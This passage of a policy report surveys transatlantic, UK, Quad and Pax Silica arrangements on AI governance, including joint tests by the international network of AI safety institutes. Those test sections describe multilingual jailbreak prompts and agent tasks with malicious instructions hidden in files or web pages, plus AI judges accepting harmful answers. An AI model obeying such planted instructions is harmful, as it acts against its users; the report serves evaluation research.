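Few of the promises were easy to check. The roadmap labels its tasks short-term or long-term but gives no dates. An outsider could verify that the two sides had set up three expert groups, mapped each other's terms and surveyed the relevant standards, but would find it harder to show that they had failed to "promote participation" or "identify opportunities to cooperate".

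The roadmap refers to wider forums much more than the US–UK texts. It names the OECD six times, and one of its stated aims is to uphold the two sides' commitment to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It uses the OECD's definition of a "tool" and suggests the new hub could add to related OECD work. The main text also names ISO and the engineering body IEEE as sources for shared terms, and includes a promise to follow World Trade Organization (WTO) principles under which governments base technical rules on international standards where they can. It never mentions the G7 or the UN.

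### The list of terms

By the fourth ministerial meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, the two sides had set up the three expert groups. The groups had mapped American and European involvement in standards work and issued a list of 65 AI terms, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023).

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* sets out a European definition, an American one and an agreed version of each term side by side, with sources. Some terms left little to reconcile, such as "profiling", for which both columns reproduce the definition in the EU's data protection regulation. The definitions of "reliability" differed more. The European definition called an AI system reliable if it behaves as expected, even on inputs that were not used in its training or testing.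 The American definition, borrowed from the OECD, concerned how close a first estimate is to later estimates of the same value. These are different properties, since a system could produce very stable estimates and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The experts chose the European definition of "reliability" and the American side's definition of "safety", which came from an ISO document and concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment.

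The United States and the European Union defined "trustworthy AI" by combining their existing definitions. The European definition required a system to be lawful, ethical and robust, while the American one listed characteristics such as reliability, security, transparency and privacy. The agreed text gives the European definition followed by the American one, and leaves open which takes precedence if they conflict.

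A separate annex lists 41 "pending" terms that the experts left undefined because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. These include "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "incident", "provider" and "foundation models". The roadmap had named two of these, "risk" and "harm", among the key terms that needed a shared definition.

There was a democratic reason for leaving contested terms off the list. In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), consumer groups warned that definitions agreed in the council could pre-empt legislation. If officials defined "bias" too narrowly, for example, the term might not cover every kind of discrimination that EU law addresses. The groups wanted domestic legislators to define such concepts. The experts largely met this objection by leaving contested terms to legislators, but this made the list less useful.

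The experts asked for outside comments over four weeks in October and November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*, their revised list, came out at the Leuven meeting with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. Lack of interest is at least as good an explanation, given so few contributions in so short a period.

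The revision also filled some of the gaps, though it did not add "risk". The new definitions of "deep fake" and "training data" drew on the AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted by then. For "AI system", the experts used the OECD's definition, which the AI Act also follows closely. The two sides therefore agreed on the most important term through a wider forum and recorded the result in their bilateral list.

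### The dialogue between the two AI bodies

At Leuven, the American AI safety institute and the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, agreed to open a dialogue. They would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends, according to USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Science|Business reported that they would work together on tools for evaluating models, which goes slightly further than the official wording. Unlike the US–UK memorandum of the same month, the joint statement does not commit them to a joint test, and it does not mention access to models.

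The dialogue began in Washington on 11 July 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, director of the U.S. institute, and Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, led a technical discussion of best practices and key risks. The European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024) reports that senior officials met again on 16 September to review the council's work since Leuven.

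In January 2023, the two sides signed a separate arrangement for joint AI research on weather and climate, emergency response, health, energy grids and agriculture. Its working groups had set milestones in some of these areas by the Leuven meeting. This work was closer to ordinary scientific cooperation than to governance.

### How much the roadmap could have achieved

Soon after the launch, in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) called the council an important platform for coordination but judged that its non-binding nature limited its impact. A harsher view is that the roadmap was bound to achieve little because the EU was writing a law with obligations while the United States was writing guidance that companies could ignore. The 41 pending terms support this view, since the experts agreed on what a chatbot is but postponed defining the terms that would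 determine each party's obligations to the others.

Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, saw the roadmap more favourably, as a practical path to cooperation. On this view, different laws are a reason to work on measurement. A regulator and a voluntary standards agency can use the same test for bias even if failing it brings a fine from one and only advice from the other. The Llama pilot supports this, since the American, British and Singaporean institutes could trace the gaps between their scores without having the same laws.

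The second view is more convincing about what was possible, but it also makes the results look worse. Legal differences should have affected the hub of metrics and the risk tracker least, and the roadmap had ensured that neither would restrict regulation. Yet the AI section of the Leuven statement, 16 months after the launch, mentions the revised list of terms and the new dialogue but reports no progress on the hub or the tracker. Differences in law can explain why "risk" stayed undefined, but a lack of staff, time or political interest more likely explains the missing website, although the official documents don't give a reason.

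### From Luleå to the Hiroshima code

The council may also have started the much better-known G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, though the sequence of events weakens that claim. If it did, the code would be a clear case of a bilateral agreement feeding into a wider forum.

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process on 19 May 2023, twelve days before the Luleå meeting. At Luleå, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, announced that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code for AI companies while legislators finished their work. She promised a draft "within the next weeks" and said it might include watermarking and external audits, according to *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*. The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said the code would be open to "all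 like-minded countries", and that Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. The EU and the United States planned to present the code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

The joint statement from the same meeting does not mention a code. It adds "special emphasis" on generative AI to the roadmap and says this work will complement the Hiroshima process. The code therefore began as remarks by officials at a press conference, and the agreed text did not commit either side to it.

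In July the White House took a different route by getting seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to agree to eight voluntary rules on matters such as security testing (Jones Day, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). In its announcement, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. A week later, in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Blinken and Raimondo wrote that the United States would "expand and internationalise these commitments" through the G7. They mentioned the TTC only as a place to align domestic approaches, although both had co-chaired the Luleå meeting where Vestager announced the code.

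On 7 September the G7's digital ministers (2023) published ten possible principles for developers and promised a code of conduct based on them. The principles' wording is very close to that of the American commitments.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 draft principles, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | "Publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "Publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
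| Sharing information | "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | "Work toward responsible information sharing among organizations developing AI and governments" |
| Security | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | "Invest in robust security controls, including cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" |
| Research | "Prioritize research on societal risks" | "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, environmental and safety risks" |

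These matches are not coincidental, and the dates show which text came first. Two of the ten G7 principles, one on risk management plans and one on technical standards, have no counterpart in the American list. Both were major subjects of the TTC roadmap, but also of the AI Act and of work at the OECD, so their inclusion does not identify a source. The G7 list also refers twice to "placing on the market", a stock phrase of EU product law. That looks like a European contribution, but the EU takes part in the G7 and could have made it there directly rather than through the TTC. Vestager floated two ideas at Luleå, watermarking and external audits. Only watermarking is in the G7 list, and it was also in the White House commitments.

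On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed the code and the finished principles, which now numbered eleven. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traces the Commission's work on the code to the announcement at Luleå. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says the code built on commitments like those made at the White House. Both had an interest in their version, since the Commission had announced the transatlantic code and Inflection was one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments. The G7 ministers' September statement credits an OECD report and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that supports AI research and policy, and does not mention the TTC.

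The documents suggest that the council played a modest role. Its May meeting publicized the idea of a code early and may have helped win support from American and European officials. Vestager's promised draft could show a larger role if its wording matches the G7 text and predates the White House commitments, but none of these official documents reproduces the draft. Judging by the available texts, the Hiroshima code drew its wording mainly from those commitments, an agreement between the American government and seven companies.

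This also makes it harder to argue that small groups of governments do the preparatory work for larger ones. The G7's process was already under way when the TTC met, and the most useful draft came from neither body.

### After January 2025

The second Trump administration did not convene the council in 2025 and dealt with Brussels mainly through tariff negotiations. It was also openly hostile to European AI rules. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance called for international regulation that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

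On 21 August 2025 the two sides published a joint statement on a framework for a trade agreement. Its AI provisions concern buying and protecting hardware. The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Once those requirements are in place, the United States will try to facilitate chip exports. The United States also intends to cap tariffs on semiconductors from the EU at 15 per cent.

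This commitment is easier to check than most of the roadmap because it specifies an amount, $40 billion, though the statement sets no deadline for the purchases. The security clause may matter more, because in it the EU plans to follow US requirements in return for easier access to chips. Under the roadmap, the two sides were to work towards shared definitions while keeping their own approaches.

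On digital rules, the two sides commit to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining them. The EU confirms that it will not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. Both sides also promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions and to support a permanent ban on such duties at the WTO. This last promise supports work in a multilateral forum but has little to do with AI governance. The EU does not promise in the statement to change the AI Act.

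The dispute continued after the trade deal. Chatham House observed in August 2025 that the deal seemed to have created more uncertainty, because the US commerce secretary had not ruled out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". Washington can cite the undefined phrase about digital barriers if it wants to raise the AI Act again, while Brussels can reply that its law is justified and therefore outside the clause.

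The roadmap drew on OECD work and sent its standards work to existing international bodies, so it neither replaced nor weakened them. The August trade statement doesn't conflict with any multilateral AI text, but the pressure around it could undermine the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU relies on the AI Act to carry out. If Brussels weakened the act in exchange for lower tariffs, the EU could find it harder to meet its obligations under the convention, and other signatories would have less reason to ratify.

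## The United Kingdom, France and the network of AI safety institutes

Britain announced an AI partnership with France a month before it signed its memorandum with the United States. On 29 February 2024 Michelle Donelan met Sylvie Retailleau, the French research minister, in London. They announced that the British AI Safety Institute would work with Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. France did not yet have its own safety institute. Britain later made similar arrangements with several other countries. Most of these partners also belong to a ten-member network of institutes that has run three joint tests.

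### The partnership with Inria

The UK government's announcement, *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024), contains very little detail about what the two institutes would do. They were to "jointly support the safe and responsible development of AI technology", but it lists no tasks, planned tests or dates, so it is hard to say what either side would have had to do to break the agreement. The £800,000 that ministers announced the same day was to help British and French researchers bid together for grants from programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. The AI partnership had no published budget.

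The link to a wider forum was clearer. France was due to host the next in-person AI summit, and the British government presented the partnership as part of the preparations. It also said the deal would bring France into "a growing global network" for safety testing, and named the American institute and the government of Singapore as earlier partners. Officials in London evidently already saw the pairings as parts of something larger, although no formal network existed for another nine months and the American memorandum was still unsigned.

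On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened, France launched its own institute, INESIA. According to LNE (2025), it brings together four existing bodies: Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation called PEReN, and LNE itself, the national testing laboratory. INESIA has no legal personality, so it is a way for the four to coordinate rather than a new agency. Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* describes it as France's contribution to the network of safety institutes.

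At the summit, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty countries signed, including France, China and India. According to BusinessCloud, the British government said the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". Britain's technical work with France continued despite this. On the day the summit opened, the network published a joint test in which the British institute ran a cybersecurity benchmark that France developed.

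In July 2025 Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron met in London for the 37th UK–France summit. Their joint text, the UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration*, mentions AI only in general terms, such as leading Europe on "safely harnessing AI", and names neither the UK's AISI nor France's INESIA. Announcements around the summit were more specific. The two institutes committed to more technical workshops on frontier AI, according to MLex's *UK, France announce AI supercomputer partnership, infrastructure shield* (2025). Outsiders could at least check whether these workshops took place. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, also listed the two institutes among the pairs of institutions that had made their partnerships official.

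In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain would work with on AI security. Other countries had become interested after AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain and France later announced a science partnership during G7 technology talks in Paris. It covers health research, AI and links between British and French supercomputers, and includes almost £900,000 from Britain (UKPOL's *UK and France Agree Science and Technology Partnership*).

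Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement was a mild test of whether technical partnerships can survive political quarrels, because the statement was not binding and refusing had few consequences for Britain. The tariff threats that stalled the American technology deal were a much harder test.

### Britain's other partners

The British pairings differ in how much they promise and in how they refer to wider bodies.

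| Partner | What the two sides agreed to do | Wider body or text mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| France, February 2024 | Support safe and responsible AI development through AISI and Inria | The AI summit in France |
| Canada, 2024 | Deepen collaboration, including between their institutes | The Bletchley Declaration and the "growing network" of institutes |
| Singapore, November 2024 | Do joint research, share information and develop testing frameworks | The network of institutes, as a possible partner on standards |
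| Australia, May 2026 | Share information on risks and testing, and do joint research | The network, whose work they aim to support |
| Germany, 2026 | Work together on research, testing and international standards | The "growing international community" of public AI security institutions |

The entry for Canada comes from the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which preceded the prime ministers' text of June 2025. *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), sets out the terms with Singapore, and an overview by the Australian Government (2026) sets out those with Australia. For Germany, Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* summarises the commitments, and the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces the passage on the wider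 community. The British government's 2024 list of recent partners includes South Korea, but for a general science deal.

None of these commitments includes a number or a deadline. The Singaporean text is the most specific about the work, but its term "testing framework" is still vague. The Australian text has the strongest reference to a wider body, because support for the network is one of its three aims. Australia's institute was still being set up when the two governments signed.

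Britain also has AI agreements that have little to do with testing. Its August 2026 declaration with Ukraine (UK government, 2026) creates no legal obligations. It puts senior defence officials in charge of delivery and starts with pilot projects.

### The launch and renaming of the network

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes them as technical organisations and traces the network to a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. The launch meeting covered AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK,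 US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that funders allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content.

The bilateral agreements helped to build the network, which then encouraged more of them. Britain's early agreements with France, the United States and Canada came before the Seoul statement or in the same few months, and they got some of the institutes used to working together, but the network's formal mandate came from a summit. Singapore's agreement with Britain dates from the month of the launch and already refers to the network. So does MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), which announced an arrangement that the two sides signed the day before the launch. Australia joined the network 18 months before it signed its memorandum with Britain.

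In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became coordinator, and the membership stayed the same.

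### The first test: one model, three sets of scores

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics and reading comprehension, and got different scores. They had chosen easy public benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

A third benchmark covered 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave it worked examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that its members concluded native speakers should help with such tests. They also discussed registering their methods before testing, so that nobody could choose a method after seeing the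 scores.

### The second test: ten languages

In the second exercise, published on 10 February 2025, the members tested whether a model's safeguards remain effective in languages other than English. They chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are openly available. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They translated these prompts, partly by machine, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

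Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on its own testing software. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and people from the institutes checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability rates of 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other, without revealing which was which. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English, and scores were lowest for jailbreaking. On privacy, however, English answers scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

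The human checks mattered because the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning, even if harmful content followed. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user run the test.

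Having one institute run the main test removed many of the software differences that had caused problems in the pilot, but differences in law and culture remained. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and assessed the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two careful testers in different countries could therefore give the same answer opposite marks, even with identical software settings.

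A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. The British institute ran Cybench, a public benchmark, and the French one, while Japan and Korea translated material to see whether the language of the prompts affected the results. Applying a lesson from the pilot, the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review quicker than in the pilot.

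### The third test: agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested models working as agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

There were three kinds of fraud and leakage tasks. Some were direct requests for harmful actions, such as submitting an application under a fake identity. Some combined a harmless job with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Others were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of messages, one of which contained a password. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped). The tools were simulated, so the agent could not send real money or data anywhere.

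*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the other in about 23 per cent. These scores are far below those of the second exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards that work in conversation are less effective once a model can act.

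Canada's testers found that the agents seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in otherwise harmless tasks in Farsi partly because they often failed to operate the translated tools and so could not finish the harmful action. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Pass rates alone would not have shown the tool failures, which Farsi speakers found by reading the transcripts.

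Human testers also disagreed with one another. Some gave nearly every case a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark cases as impossible to judge. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The two AI judges disagreed with the human testers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* took this as a sign that AI judges cannot yet replace people for this work.

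In the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU testers first ran two open models with identical settings and then varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, occurred in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

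The published findings are inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, raising the temperature hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. The detailed analysis is more believable because it explains that Model F's other settings already limited the randomness. The error doesn't change the advice to tune the temperature for each model.

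### From common methods to common tests

The three exercises show fairly clearly how a few agreements between pairs of institutes can lead to a working group of ten. An institute first needs a partner willing to show it code and logs, which is easier to arrange with one trusted government than with many. The two run the same test and find out why their numbers differ. They can then write down the settings that matter, and institutes that join later can follow them. In these exercises, the institutes tried a test before they agreed on a method, and the agreed method then made a larger test possible.

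The number of institutes running models grew from three in the pilot to four in the second exercise and six in the third, according to records in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and keeping logs. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators as well as governments, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In Ruggie's terms, this is a small step from a private arrangement towards general rules, although only ten members wrote the guidance.

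The network has not replaced any wider forum, but it is harder to show that it has contributed to one. An international standard that adopted the network's methods would be good evidence that it had, and UK AISI expects the work to need continued coordination with standards bodies.

### Where the network falls short

The network has ten members, which is few for tests meant to cover the world's languages. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and the AI judges were least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division of labour, and the published reports may leave out some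 of the smaller participants' work. Still, an institute that only translates and marks answers cannot repeat a test when a new model comes out.

The network also has no power over developers. Its three testing exercises studied methods, mostly on open models that anyone could download, and did not determine whether a company could release a model. In the second and third, the members did not reveal which model got which score, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product. Membership also gives an institute no right to see unreleased models. Britain was the network's coordinator when the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, but that role gave it no basis for claiming access.

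The network depends on its member governments staying interested, and American interest has been uneven. The United States co-led the pilot, contributed only comments on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise and was absent from the third. The change of administration in January 2025 may be the cause, but much of the work on the second exercise must have been done before it. American methods have remained influential. The third exercise used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built, and the Seoul guidance builds on a NIST document. The United States was still listed as a member in July 2026. Adan and colleagues found that the network had published no fourth joint test by October 2026. The pace of shared testing had therefore slowed well before the dispute over access.

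China was not a founding member of the network and has not joined since. The members can download an open Chinese model and test it, as they did with Llama and Mistral, but they have no shared method with Chinese testers and no way to get access to Chinese companies' unreleased models. China signed the Paris statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign, so signing declarations is a poor guide to which countries will test models together. Kendall argued for working with "middle powers" because the United States and China dominate the technology, and of those two only the United States belongs to the network.

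## The Quad and Pax Silica

The Quad is a diplomatic group made up of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It has no treaty or secretariat and works through meetings of leaders, ministers and officials. Every member except India also belongs to the network of safety institutes. The Quad took up technology in 2021, before any of those institutes existed, and started with shared principles. By November 2026 all four members had joined Pax Silica, a larger American-led group that deals mainly with the supply of chips, minerals, energy and data centres for AI. This shift offers some support for the broader argument that governments in small groups have moved from discussing common rules for AI to discussing common suppliers.

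### The Quad's principles and standards work

The Quad's leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies in March 2021. According to the Observer Research Foundation (2022), its four subjects were technical standards, 5G networks, horizon-scanning (watching for new technologies) and technology supply chains. AI was not a separate subject.

The leaders met in Washington that September and issued the *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), which affirmed that "shared democratic values and respect for universal human rights" should shape technology. The Hindu saw the principles as a sign that the four countries wanted to develop common standards, and noted that none of the summit's statements named China, although many of the outcomes were plainly designed with it in mind. The passage on values isn't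 a substantive commitment, since nobody could check whether a government had kept it. The phrase "universal human rights" is too general to count as a reference to a multilateral text.

Suppliers were part of the agenda from the beginning. At the same summit, the leaders launched an initiative to map global semiconductor manufacturing capacity, identify weak points and make supply more secure. InnovationAus' *Quad commitment on semiconductor supply chain, tech principles* describes the mapping and the principles as part of the same cooperation. The mapping was more concrete than the principles because it called for a specific product that outsiders could ask to see.

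The standards work had a clearer link to wider forums. In Tokyo in May 2022, the leaders announced an International Standards Cooperation Network, through which the four countries would work together in bodies such as the ITU. The later *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*, on the site of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, supports industry-led, consensus-based international standards. Four governments cannot produce such standards alone, so the Quad's position depends on larger bodies continuing to work. Cooperation could also help the four agree on a position before they meet with other members of those bodies, who might not welcome this.

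In July 2025 a national contact point added the 2021 principles to an OECD database of AI initiatives (OECD, *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use*, 2025). The database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. An entry makes a text easier to find but isn't evidence that the OECD has adopted anything from it.

### AI-ENGAGE and the Wilmington declaration

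The Quad's best-known AI programme, AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture), supports joint research on how AI, robotics and sensors could help farmers in the Indo-Pacific. The Quad leaders announced it in 2023. In their September 2024 declaration from Wilmington, Delaware, they offered a first round of more than $7.5 million in funding and welcomed a memorandum of cooperation between the four countries' science agencies. They also looked forward to Quad BioExplore, a project that would use AI to study biological data from non-human species.

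The $7.5 million is a substantive commitment, because anyone can check whether the agencies award the money. It is also small for four governments of this size, and it pays for applied research. Better crop sensors are useful, but they give forums such as the UN Dialogue or the G7 little to build on in discussions of AI rules.

The leaders' summits lapsed after Wilmington. AI-ENGAGE's scientists could keep spending their grants without a summit, but only the leaders could give the group's AI work a new direction. The foreign ministers kept meeting, and in July 2025 they launched an initiative on critical minerals, which again concerned supply. Since then, the most prominent AI text signed by all four countries has come from Pax Silica.

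### The deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea on 28 and 29 October 2025, about six weeks after the British one. Their AI sections follow the British model. They support "pro-innovation" policy and exports across the full stack of AI technology, and they have CAISI work with each partner's safety institute on measurement and standards. This is a weaker role for the institutes than in the US–UK memorandum of 2024, which promised a joint test. Trump also settled tariff and investment terms with both governments on the same trip. The timing doesn't show that the technology work depends on trade, but each partner had reason to see the two as a package. The suspension of the British deal that December showed how Washington could use technology deals to put pressure on partners over trade.

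In Japan's case the bilateral work led directly to Pax Silica. In a joint statement of 11 December 2025, the day before the launch, Japan welcomed the initiative, and the two governments said that their cooperation could prepare the way for approaching other Indo-Pacific partners together. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the statement. The bilateral agreement thus helped to build a larger arrangement, though one still limited to chosen partners.

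Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the overall design as "hub-and-spoke", with one shared declaration and separate agreements between the United States and each partner. This lets Washington ask each country for what it does best, such as refining minerals or packaging chips. It also means the partners negotiate with Washington one at a time.

### What the Pax Silica texts contain

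The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India signed later, and by March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was discussing what India could expect from it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten more partners joined around the time of a second summit in Washington in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

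The group has produced three main texts, each with a different set of signatories.

| Text | Signatories | What they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on AI supply chains and protect sensitive technology |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Favour "pro-growth" regulation and explore joint exports of AI technology |
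| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10, including all four Quad members | Define what needs protection and propose five working groups |

The first declaration is non-binding, and its main verbs are "encourage", "support" and "seek". It has had two versions. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original, in which the signatories wanted to build "only trusted information networks", free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". This was the closest the text came to a restraint. The version on the Lithuanian government's site, *Pax Silica Declaration*, omits "only" and the condition about control. It also changes "coercive" dependencies to "excessive" ones, shortens "state-backed overcapacity" to "overcapacity", and removes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy.

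Neither version names China, but a government that signed the original would have trouble justifying a purchase of Chinese network equipment. The softer version avoids that problem. The new wording may have made it easier to bring in governments that trade heavily with China, or that didn't want to sign a text built around an American president.

Neither version names a multilateral forum either, although the OECD attended the first summit as a guest. Both describe trustworthy AI systems as "essential" to security and prosperity but offer no way to check whether a system is trustworthy. They include no shared test or incident channel and give the safety institutes no role, even though six of the seven founders, all but Israel, belonged to the institutes' network.

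The June statement, which 35 countries signed, is more directly about AI policy. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and cross-border flows of venture capital. It mentions testing once, as something that builders, start-ups and others should be able to do with their own AI ecosystems, and includes no call for anyone outside a company to test a model. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This summary goes slightly further than the text, which never mentions strict regulation and would let a signatory argue that its own strict law promotes innovation.

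Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the four Quad members, Britain, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It defines two kinds of assets that need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the five proposed working groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in major industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience.

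"Security" here mostly means keeping technology out of hostile hands and keeping supplies moving. A perfectly guarded model can still help a customer plan a cyberattack, a danger neither definition covers. The working group on security and resilience could address it, but nothing in the group's title commits it to doing so. Like the earlier texts, the declaration is political, and any specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out.

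### Money and projects

Signing the declaration gives a government access to American officials, investors and companies more than it imposes duties. The June summit brought technology executives and prominent investors together with officials from at least two dozen countries seeking partnerships, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean found few tangible results by that summer. One was the Foundry School, a project with Stanford University to develop training for the industry.

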